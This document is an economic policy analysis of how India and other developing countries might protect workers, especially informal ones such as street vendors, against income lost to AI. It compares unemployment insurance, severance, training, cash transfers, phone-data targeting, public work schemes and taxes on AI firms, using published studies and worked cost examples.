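Spending on food rose too, so the increase wasn't just people using the cash to replace things like a fridge. The lump sum seems to have caused the increase, because workers fired for misconduct, who got no payments, cut their spending at once. The receipts leave out housing and most services, so the percentages don't describe a household's whole budget.

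Workers also failed to prepare for the end of their monthly insurance payments, although they knew when it would come. Their spending on food and other non-durable goods stayed level until the last payment, then dropped by 8–13%. Gerard and Naritomi attribute both patterns to present bias, a tendency to give too much weight to today's wants. Many workers seem aware of this tendency, since most of the claimants the researchers interviewed would not have wanted all their insurance money at once, commonly citing the need to control their spending.

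A lump sum may be better for someone who wants to start a business, because a dismissed clerk can't buy a delivery scooter with one month's benefit. The IGC, a research centre for economic growth, says in a summary of the Brazilian findings that forced savings can pay for large investments that workers couldn't otherwise make. A government could offer monthly payments by default and a lump sum to those who ask for it.

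A Brazilian study by Britto, cited by Liepmann and Pignatti, found that longer monthly unemployment insurance reduced formal employment more than severance pay did in the short run, but that the effects later became similar.

### Individual savings accounts

A third approach is to make each worker save for her own unemployment. In Chile, workers and employers pay into individual accounts, and a shared fund can help those whose savings are too small. A worker has less reason to put off taking a formal job when she is spending her own savings.

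In Brazil's version, the employer deposits 8% of the worker's wage into a severance account every month. If the firm lays her off, she can withdraw the whole balance, and the firm must add 40% of what it has deposited. Gerard and Naritomi found that the interest barely kept up with inflation, so workers had little reason to leave the money in the account.

A savings account moves a worker's money from good times to bad, while insurance also moves money from workers who keep their jobs to those who lose them. Jordan's scheme shows the limits of relying on savings. Money that workers draw beyond their contributions is closer to a loan than to insurance because, according to Gerard and Gonzaga, they must repay it when they retire.

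The table compares three invented schemes for people who earn ₹20,000 a month. The insurance requires six months of contributions and then pays half the wage for up to six months. The account receives 4% of wages and earns no interest. Severance is half a month's pay for each completed year.

| Worker | Insurance | Savings account | Severance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months in the job, then six months without work | ₹60,000 | ₹4,800 | None |
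| Ten years in the job, then one month without work | ₹10,000 | ₹96,000 | ₹100,000 |
| Ten years in the job, then six months without work | ₹60,000 | ₹96,000 | ₹100,000 |
| Ten years as a clerk off the books, then six months without work | None | None | None in practice |

Savings accounts and severance give the most money to people with long careers, whether or not they need it. They do very little for recently hired workers, whose jobs AI seems to threaten most. If AI is the main worry, insurance is the best of the three, and the shared fund is the most useful part of Chile's approach.

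### Workers whom all three schemes miss

Street vendors get nothing from any of these schemes, and each scheme also leaves out some formal workers. Insurance pays nothing to people who haven't contributed for long enough, and it stops while some are still looking for work. Savings run out, and a bankrupt employer may never pay severance.

Making informal workers eligible for unemployment insurance doesn't ensure that they receive it. In Mauritius, a dismissed informal employee can claim the same benefit as a formal one, and the government pays if it can't recover contributions from the employer. But the worker needs a letter of termination, and the employer must confirm the details. An employer who has kept a worker off the books has a reason not to do either. Liepmann and Pignatti report that only 3% of people who lose an informal job enter the scheme.

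Informal workers may even help pay for insurance they can't use. Brazil finances its scheme with a 0.65% tax on firms' sales. If firms pass the tax on in higher prices, an informal vegetable seller pays part of it whenever she buys soap. IZA World of Labor's *Does unemployment insurance offer incentives to take jobs in the formal sector?* warns that unemployment insurance can move money from poorer workers to richer ones in this kind of economy. Gerard and Gonzaga calculate that a payroll tax of about 2.5% would cover Brazil's benefits, and this tax would fall mainly on the workers who could claim them.

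A payroll tax gives employers another reason to hire informally. Workers may accept the tax if they value the insurance, but those who expect never to qualify would probably prefer the cash.

### The record of job training

People who enter Mauritius's benefit scheme must choose job placement, training or help starting a business, and about 85% choose placement. Liepmann and Pignatti don't establish why, but a person whose benefit drops from 90% to 60% of her wage after three months has good reason to look for work right away.

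Carranza and McKenzie (2023), in *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries*, explain that training is meant for jobseekers who lack the skills employers want, while job-search help is meant for suitable workers and employers who have trouble finding each other. Neither does much about a shortage of jobs.

A 2017 review by McKenzie found that government-run programmes in developing countries had rather small effects. In a later summary, Carranza and McKenzie are still cautious but a little more optimistic, because newer programmes have improved how they design courses, choose participants and deliver help.

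If a training course helps few people find work, it can be expensive per additional job even when it costs little per trainee. Suppose a state trains 1,000 people at ₹30,000 each, and 600 of them have jobs a year later. If 570 of 1,000 similar people found work without the course, the training added only 30 jobs, though the training ministry might announce 600. Each additional job cost ₹1 million, more than three years' pay for the average salaried man in India. If ten of those 30 jobs would otherwise have gone to other applicants, the cost per additional job rises to ₹1.5 million.

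In another review, Levy Yeyati and colleagues find better results for some programmes, with significant positive effects from vocational training, wage subsidies and help for independent workers. They identify programme length, payments to participants, individual follow-up and the choice of activities as important to success. Payments and follow-up add to the cost, so a more effective programme isn't necessarily better value.

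Counting how many trainees have jobs can also miss a course's benefits, because someone who moves from casual labour to a salaried job counts as employed both before and after. An evaluation in India should therefore measure earnings, days of work and social insurance as well.

### Training for a job that AI may take next

Retraining people for a particular kind of job is risky because the job may no longer exist when the course ends, and AI increases that risk. A school leaver in India who trained for call-centre work or manual software testing a few years ago would now be entering a field where demand seems to be among the weakest in office work. Demand is growing for specialists in AI and cybersecurity, but a short course won't qualify most invoice clerks for those jobs.

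Trades such as electrical work look safer for now, since generative AI can't wire a house. But a town needs only so many electricians, so if several training centres follow the same forecast, their graduates will compete with one another and with the electricians already working there.

The other problem is how informal workers would live while they train. A casual labourer who works 20 days a month at ₹455 a day earns ₹9,100 a month. If he stops working to take a free four-month course, he loses ₹36,400 in wages. If he then finds a job that pays ₹12,000 a month, he earns ₹2,900 more than before and needs nearly 13 months to recover what he lost. If AI takes over the new job after a year and he goes back to labouring, he would have been better off without the course.

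Even those figures hold only if he gets the job. If half the trainees do and the rest go back to labouring, the average trainee gains only ₹1,450 a month and needs about 25 months to break even. A self-employed woman may lose more than her daily takings, because her regular customers could find another stall while she is away.

A stipend would shift some of this risk to the government. Replacing half the labourer's earnings for four months would cost ₹18,200, or ₹18.2 billion for a million trainees, excluding teachers' pay. Evening classes would cost less but take longer to finish, and a labourer may struggle to learn much after a day of carrying bricks.

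Paid training with an employer comes closest to solving both problems, because trainees earn while they learn and at least one firm wants the skill. Few employers will pay to train someone for a job they expect to automate, so their willingness to share the cost is also a useful sign that the job will last. Finding enough of these employers is difficult, and will be more so if junior office jobs, which used to provide this kind of training, become scarcer.

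## What could protect workers whose loss of income is not recorded?

A vegetable seller who loses customers has no dismissal letter to prove she has lost income. The government can help her only if it pays people without requiring proof of a loss, or uses other evidence, such as a fall in office jobs near where she sells. Guaranteed public work has the best evidence in India, where a better-run scheme raised private wages, but the guarantee covers only villages. Cash payments could reach far more people. Paying ₹1,000 a month to each of India's 490 million informal workers would cost about 1.7% of GDP, and taxes on foreign AI companies would cover very little of that.

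### What the World Bank and the ILO propose

The World Bank estimates that 1.6 billion workers in low- and middle-income countries have no social protection. Its World Development Report recommends separating benefits from jobs, for instance by giving each worker an account that she keeps when she changes employer or starts working through an app. Rwanda's EjoHeza, a voluntary savings scheme that began in 2017, works this way. It has no minimum contribution, and the government pays the running costs. It took five years to reach 3 million savers.

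The World Bank also wants support to start automatically. A programme in Africa's Sahel region sends cash quickly when early-warning indicators point to a climate shock, which improved families' consumption and income in Niger. For AI, the suggested triggers include a jump in unemployment claims in one occupation, an unusual fall in employment in one industry, and signs that firms are automating. These triggers would work for call-centre agents, but none measures a vegetable seller's takings. Even for lost office jobs, claims are a weak signal in a country where only about one worker in 15 has unemployment insurance.

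The proposed order of coverage has a similar weakness. Governments would start with formal employees, larger firms and major platforms, where they have the most administrative capacity, and then turn to the workers most exposed to AI. This is practical, but people with the least protection would wait longest. The seller might not qualify even then, because AI can't do her job and her exposure score doesn't account for her customers.

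A government could instead adapt the Sahel approach to job losses by paying every informal worker registered in a district if office employment there fell by, say, 10% in a year. Nobody would have to prove a loss, but some recipients would have lost nothing, and a seller just outside the district might lose half her trade and get no payment. The idea needs a trial, because job losses are harder to observe from a distance than drought.

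*A moment of choice* (2026), a report by ILO Director-General Gilbert Houngbo, puts more weight on labour institutions. Houngbo argues that the productivity gains of earlier technologies led to broad social progress only with the support of labour law, social protection, trade unions and collective bargaining. He wants governments to protect all workers and to involve unions and employers in decisions about AI.

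The ILO also has a standard on moving people into formal work, Recommendation 204. According to WIEGO's *Ten years after R204* (2025), the standard sets out steps to stop formal jobs from becoming informal and to help workers of every employment status into the formal economy. *Our Struggle Pays Off* (2025), an account by the domestic workers' federation IDWF, reports that governments, unions and employers adopted a resolution on the same subject at the ILO's 2025 conference.

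Both organisations want to cover more people, but the World Bank would attach protection to the worker regardless of her job, while the ILO also tries to make the job formal. The ILO's approach offers more to a clerk whose employer keeps him off the books than to the vegetable seller. A formal contract would give the clerk severance rights and employer contributions. Registering the seller's business might get her a pension, but it wouldn't restore the custom she has lost. The World Bank's approach suits her better, provided that the government pays into her account, since she may have little to save.

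Formalisation is also slow. mind's *Informal economy and slow wage growth hamper decent work, ILO says* (2026) reports ILO figures showing that there are 2.1 billion informal workers and that the informal economy grew by 0.3 percentage points between 2015 and 2025, the decade after Recommendation 204. This suggests that workers will need some protection long before most of them have formal jobs. It doesn't prove that the recommendation failed, because the workforce has grown fastest in countries where informal work is most common.

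### Four ways to support an informal worker

The table compares four forms of support for Indian workers. The costs are rough and buy different amounts of protection.

| Support | Whom it reaches | What triggers payment | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for all informal workers, ₹1,000 a month | All 490 million, if the government can identify them | Nothing, it arrives every month | ₹5.88 trillion |
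| Cash for the poorest 21% of them, ₹1,000 a month | Some of the poorest, plus others by mistake | A low score on a poverty test | ₹1.23 trillion, plus screening |
| Guaranteed public work | Rural households able to do manual work | A request for work | ₹2 trillion |
| Insurance not tied to an employer, with a ₹100 monthly subsidy | People who sign up and contribute | An event the insurer can check, such as illness or old age | Up to ₹0.59 trillion |

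The central government expects the new rural scheme to cost ₹1.51 trillion over nine months, and the figure for public work extends that to a full year. The insurance figure assumes that all 490 million workers join, which is unlikely if they have to contribute.

Insurance is the cheapest of the four partly because it wouldn't cover the seller's main risk. An insurer can check whether she is ill or has reached 60, but it can't easily tell whether her reported sales fell because an office closed, because she took a week off, or because she left half of them out. Thailand and Costa Rica subsidise pension contributions for some workers outside ordinary employment, and such schemes are worth having for old age. Insurance against income lost to AI suits delivery riders better, because the app company records their orders and earnings.

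The payment in the first row isn't universal, because it is reserved for informal workers. India's database of these workers relies on people's own descriptions of their work, so others would be tempted to register. Paying all of the roughly 1.07 billion people aged 15 and over would avoid this problem but raise the cost to ₹12.9 trillion. It would also reach women who left the labour force after losing weeding work to tractors, whom a scheme for workers would miss.

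### Small payments to everyone or larger ones to the poor

A government with a fixed budget can make small payments to everyone or larger ones to people it believes are poor. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) estimates the effects of this trade-off with data from Indonesia and Peru. Its estimates account for targeting mistakes and the cost of screening people, but not for the psychological burden of having to apply for help as a poor person.

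Governments often misjudge who needs aid because informal workers rarely file tax returns. They often use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's living standard from things an official can see, such as its roof, its fridge and the number of children. At least 50 low- and middle-income countries use such tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods of identifying the poorest 21% of households, checking each against the actual spending of about 5,000 households in southern Bangladesh. The table applies the results to an invented budget that could pay either every household ₹1,000 a month or 21% of households ₹4,762 a month, ignoring screening costs.

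| Who receives the money | Share of poor households reached | Average payment per poor household |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | ₹1,000 |
| Households picked by a survey of their assets | 52% | ₹2,476 |
| Households picked from phone records | 32% | ₹1,524 |
| Households picked by their neighbours at a meeting | 26% | ₹1,238 |
| Households picked at random | 21% | ₹1,000 |

When payments are targeted using the asset survey, poor households receive two and a half times as much on average as they do from universal payments, but 48% of them get nothing. The higher average is a good argument for targeting if the aim is to move as much money as possible to the poor, but a weaker one if the aim is to make sure nobody goes without.

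Another problem with using poverty tests to protect workers from AI is that they measure poverty rather than lost income. The vegetable seller has the same roof and fridge the week after the offices close, so her score doesn't change. She may never have been among the poorest fifth, and she could lose a third of her income without joining them. Aiken and others estimate in separate work that the tests also lose an average of 9 percentage points of accuracy for each year since the survey.

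### Finding poor people through their phones

Phone records offer a faster way to choose recipients. Togo tried this during the pandemic, after launching an emergency cash programme called Novissi in April 2020. Novissi paid people about $10 every two weeks by mobile money. The government had no register of poor households, so it first paid people around the capital who had described their work as informal when they registered to vote.

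That rule made sense for a lockdown, which stopped many informal workers from earning, but it would have been a bad way to find the poorest people in rural areas. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, calculated that it would have picked out 22% of the poorest group there, fewer than a random draw. Informality is therefore a poor guide to poverty, even where it is a reasonable guide to who has lost work.

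The researchers helped the government extend the programme to the countryside. They first used satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed a sample of phone users and trained a model to recognise how poorer people used their phones. The model gave each subscriber a score, and the money went to those with the lowest scores.

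The method still missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach, but the other methods available at the time would have missed 59–78%. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because the researchers had no data on what people spent for the rural programme, so they judged the model against a proxy means test that explains only about 48% of the variation in spending. People without access to a phone couldn't receive the money. The model's precision also dropped by 10–14% when the model or its data was about 18 months old.

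Results in Bangladesh were worse. Aiken and colleagues gave a model 1,578 measures of how each person used a phone, including calls, top-ups and movements between phone masts. The model identified only 32% of the poorest households. One reason may be that the study covered a small area where most people had similar incomes, which makes it harder to tell the poor from their neighbours. According to the World Bank, only 45% of households thought the selection was fair.

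Screening people with phone records cost about $47,000, compared with $178,000 for an asset survey. In a $5 million programme with 21,000 recipients, the saving would raise each payment from $229 to $236, but the extra $7 didn't make up for the targeting mistakes. On the researchers' measure of welfare, which gives more weight to money that reaches poorer people, the asset survey achieved 58.5% of the gain from perfect targeting and phone records achieved 45.1%. In Togo, where surveys cost more and the phone model was more accurate, phone records did slightly better than the survey, with 68.1% compared with 65.7%.

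The choice between phone records and a survey depends largely on a programme's budget per household screened. If a survey costs $4 per household, phone records are better when that budget is below about $15 at the accuracy found in Bangladesh, or below about $51 at the accuracy found in Togo. The targeted Indian payment in the earlier table would cost about $13 billion a year, or about $44 for each of the roughly 300 million households screened. Phone records would therefore be the better choice only if they were as accurate as in Togo.

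The clearest advantage of phone records is speed. A model that uses them to estimate poverty takes a few weeks to train, while a survey of every household can take months or years, according to *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of Afghanistan. Low phone ownership can ruin the results, according to the same study, so phone records are most useful in an emergency when a government has nothing better. They might also reveal a sudden loss of income, for instance if a seller halved her spending on phone credit. However, the models in Togo and Bangladesh predicted how poor people were, not how much income they had just lost.

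### A 12-year promise in Kenya

The largest trial of a basic income, in rural Kenya, gives some idea of how regular cash affects informal businesses. GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for 12 years. Adults in 80 other villages got the same amount for two years, and a third group of villages received lump sums equal to the two years of payments. Another 100 villages got nothing, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*.

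*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports results after about two years, when all three groups had received similar amounts. Two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. In villages with the 12-year promise, the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and their combined revenue after costs nearly doubled. The average business therefore earned more despite having more competitors. Most of the growth was in shops, whose customers had more money to spend.

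People did not work less overall. They spent fewer hours on hired farm work and more in their own businesses, and wages rose. Households consumed 5% more, mostly food. There was no detectable rise in prices, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

Cash paid to a whole neighbourhood can help sellers who have lost customers by replacing some of the missing spending. But the Kenyan money came from donors abroad and equalled about 15% of a village's usual spending. A national programme would raise most of its money from domestic taxes, which would reduce spending elsewhere. The effect on Indian sellers would probably be smaller, and would depend on whether the taxpayers had been buying from them.

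Lump sums helped businesses at least as much as the promise of 12 years of payments, while two years of small payments helped them less. Andrew Zeitlin, a Georgetown University economist who did not work on the trial, told Michigan Public (2023) that this was impressive because the 12 years of payments were worth far more in total. A single payment may therefore be a cheaper way to help a seller who needs to buy a fridge or move to a busier street. Regular payments improved people's mental health more, perhaps because recipients knew more money was coming even if their business failed.

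*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses when the pandemic came, but suffered somewhat less hunger, sickness and depression than people without the payments. The cash protected the people who ran the businesses, at least modestly, but it did not protect the businesses from a collapse in trade, which is the kind of shock a seller faces when nearby offices close.

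### How public work raised private wages

Public work needs no poverty test because few people with a better option will dig ponds for about ₹283 a day. The drawback is that workers lose whatever else they would have earned that day, so a village seller who would have made ₹200 from trading gains only ₹83.

The scheme can also help people who never work on it. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*, studied a reform that improved how the southern state of Andhra Pradesh ran India's old job guarantee, mainly by paying workers through biometric smartcards. The state introduced the reform in random order across 157 sub-districts of about 60,000 people each, so the researchers could compare areas that had it with areas still waiting.

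The reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%. Only 14% of the extra income came from the scheme itself. A study that counted only the scheme's own wages would have missed the rest, which came mostly from higher wages and more jobs with private employers.

Higher wages can increase employment where a few landowners do most of the hiring, although economists often expect them to reduce it. Suppose a landowner pays ten labourers ₹250 a day. To attract an eleventh, he would have to offer ₹260 and pay the other ten the same, so the extra man would cost him ₹360 a day. If that man's work is worth ₹330, the landowner stops at ten. Now suppose the public scheme becomes a dependable alternative, and nobody will work for him for less than ₹280. The eleventh man then adds only ₹280 to the wage bill, because the other ten already get ₹280, so the landowner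 hires him.

The results fit this explanation. Labourers held out for higher pay, returns to land fell, and employment grew more in villages where fewer people owned most of the land. Landowners lost some income, and Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings* points out that this helps explain why they had strongly opposed the scheme when it began. Non-farm businesses also grew, probably because labourers had more to spend.

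This is strong evidence for public work in villages. An earlier version of the paper, *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, found that the gains came without any increase in spending on the scheme. How well officials run the new rural scheme may therefore matter more than the number of days of work it guarantees. The smartcards helped workers by getting wages to them more reliably, but a digital check that keeps people off the worksite could hurt them.

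The result may not hold in cities. An urban guarantee would cover the seller in Pune, but urban labourers usually have more employers to choose from, so public work might do less to raise private wages. The seller might also be too old to dig, or have children to look after. Cash would be better for people in her position.

### What ₹1,000 a month would cost

The cost of paying ₹1,000 a month to all of India's informal workers is

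490 million × ₹1,000 × 12 = ₹5.88 trillion a year

India's GDP was about ₹350 trillion in the 2025–26 financial year, and the central government collected about ₹40 trillion in taxes, including the share it passes on to the states. The payments would therefore cost about 1.7% of GDP, or 15% of central tax revenue.

The payment would be large enough for a worker to notice, but too small to replace a large loss of income. It equals about 16% of the average self-employed woman's earnings and 6% of the average self-employed man's. A day labourer whose work falls from six days a week to four loses about ₹3,900 a month, and the payment would cover roughly a quarter of that. The government can't tell which labourers have lost work, so covering the full loss would mean paying everyone ₹3,900 a month, which would cost about 6.6% of GDP.

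The World Bank calls the cost of wider social protection "real but manageable". Lower-middle-income countries spend an average of 3.7% of GDP on social protection benefits, and the world spends about 8% of GDP on subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing, some of which could go to social protection instead. Redirecting subsidies is harder in India, where nearly half of informal workers farm. A farmer who lost ₹1,500 a month in subsidies and gained ₹1,000 in cash would be worse off, though a landless labourer who never got the subsidies would gain from the same ₹1,000.

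### Taxing AI profits made abroad

Many of the profits from AI will go to foreign companies, mostly American ones, and it is unclear whether India can tax them. One option is a levy on what foreign companies sell in India. India introduced a 6% levy on foreign companies' online advertising revenue in 2016 but dropped it in 2025, during trade tension with the United States. Another option is a plan negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It would let the countries where the largest multinationals have customers share the right to tax a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue.

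Suppose an American AI company has $100 billion in revenue worldwide and $30 billion in profit, and makes $3 billion of its sales in India. A 6% levy on those sales would raise $180 million. The OECD plan would divide a quarter of the profit above $10 billion, or $5 billion, among countries by sales. India's 3% share would be $150 million, and taxing it at 35% would raise about $53 million. The cash payments would cost about $63 billion a year, so the levy would cover 0.3% of them and the OECD plan less than 0.1%.

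A 6% levy would pay for the whole programme only if foreign AI companies sold ₹98 trillion of services in India each year, equal to 28% of the country's GDP. Because the levy taxes sales rather than profits, even companies that make a loss would owe it. Companies may also pass it on to Indian customers, and the United States may retaliate with tariffs. The OECD plan requires a treaty that the United States would have to accept, and negotiations have been stuck for years.

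Neither tax would apply in the case that may hurt India most. If an insurer in Chicago stops sending claims to Chennai and buys AI from a company in California instead, Indian workers lose work, but there is no sale or profit in India to tax. India's tax revenue also falls because the outsourcing company in Chennai earns less.

Taxing Indian firms that replace workers with AI would in principle be easier to enforce. The World Bank suggests that platforms and large firms that gain from AI could pay fees tied to reskilling. But officials would struggle to decide which jobs AI had replaced, and an outsourcing company that paid the fee might lose contracts to a rival in the Philippines. Money reserved for reskilling would also not help a seller whose only problem is a lack of customers.

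An ordinary profit tax doesn't require a definition of automation. In the earlier example of an employer who replaced 100 clerks with imported AI, informal sellers lost ₹225,000 a month in takings and the owners gained ₹1.5 million. A 25% tax on that gain would raise ₹375,000 a month, more than enough to compensate the sellers but not the clerks, who lost ₹1 million. The tax would raise less if competition forced the employer to pass its savings on to foreign clients, as seems to be happening in Indian IT.

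India would therefore have to pay for most of the programme from broader taxes at home. Household spending is roughly 60% of GDP, so a tax of about 3% on all of it would raise enough to pay every informal worker ₹1,000 a month, if nobody avoided it. A vegetable seller who spends ₹6,000 a month would pay ₹180 in tax and gain ₹820 overall. A salaried household with no informal workers that spends ₹60,000 a month would pay ₹1,800 and receive no payment.
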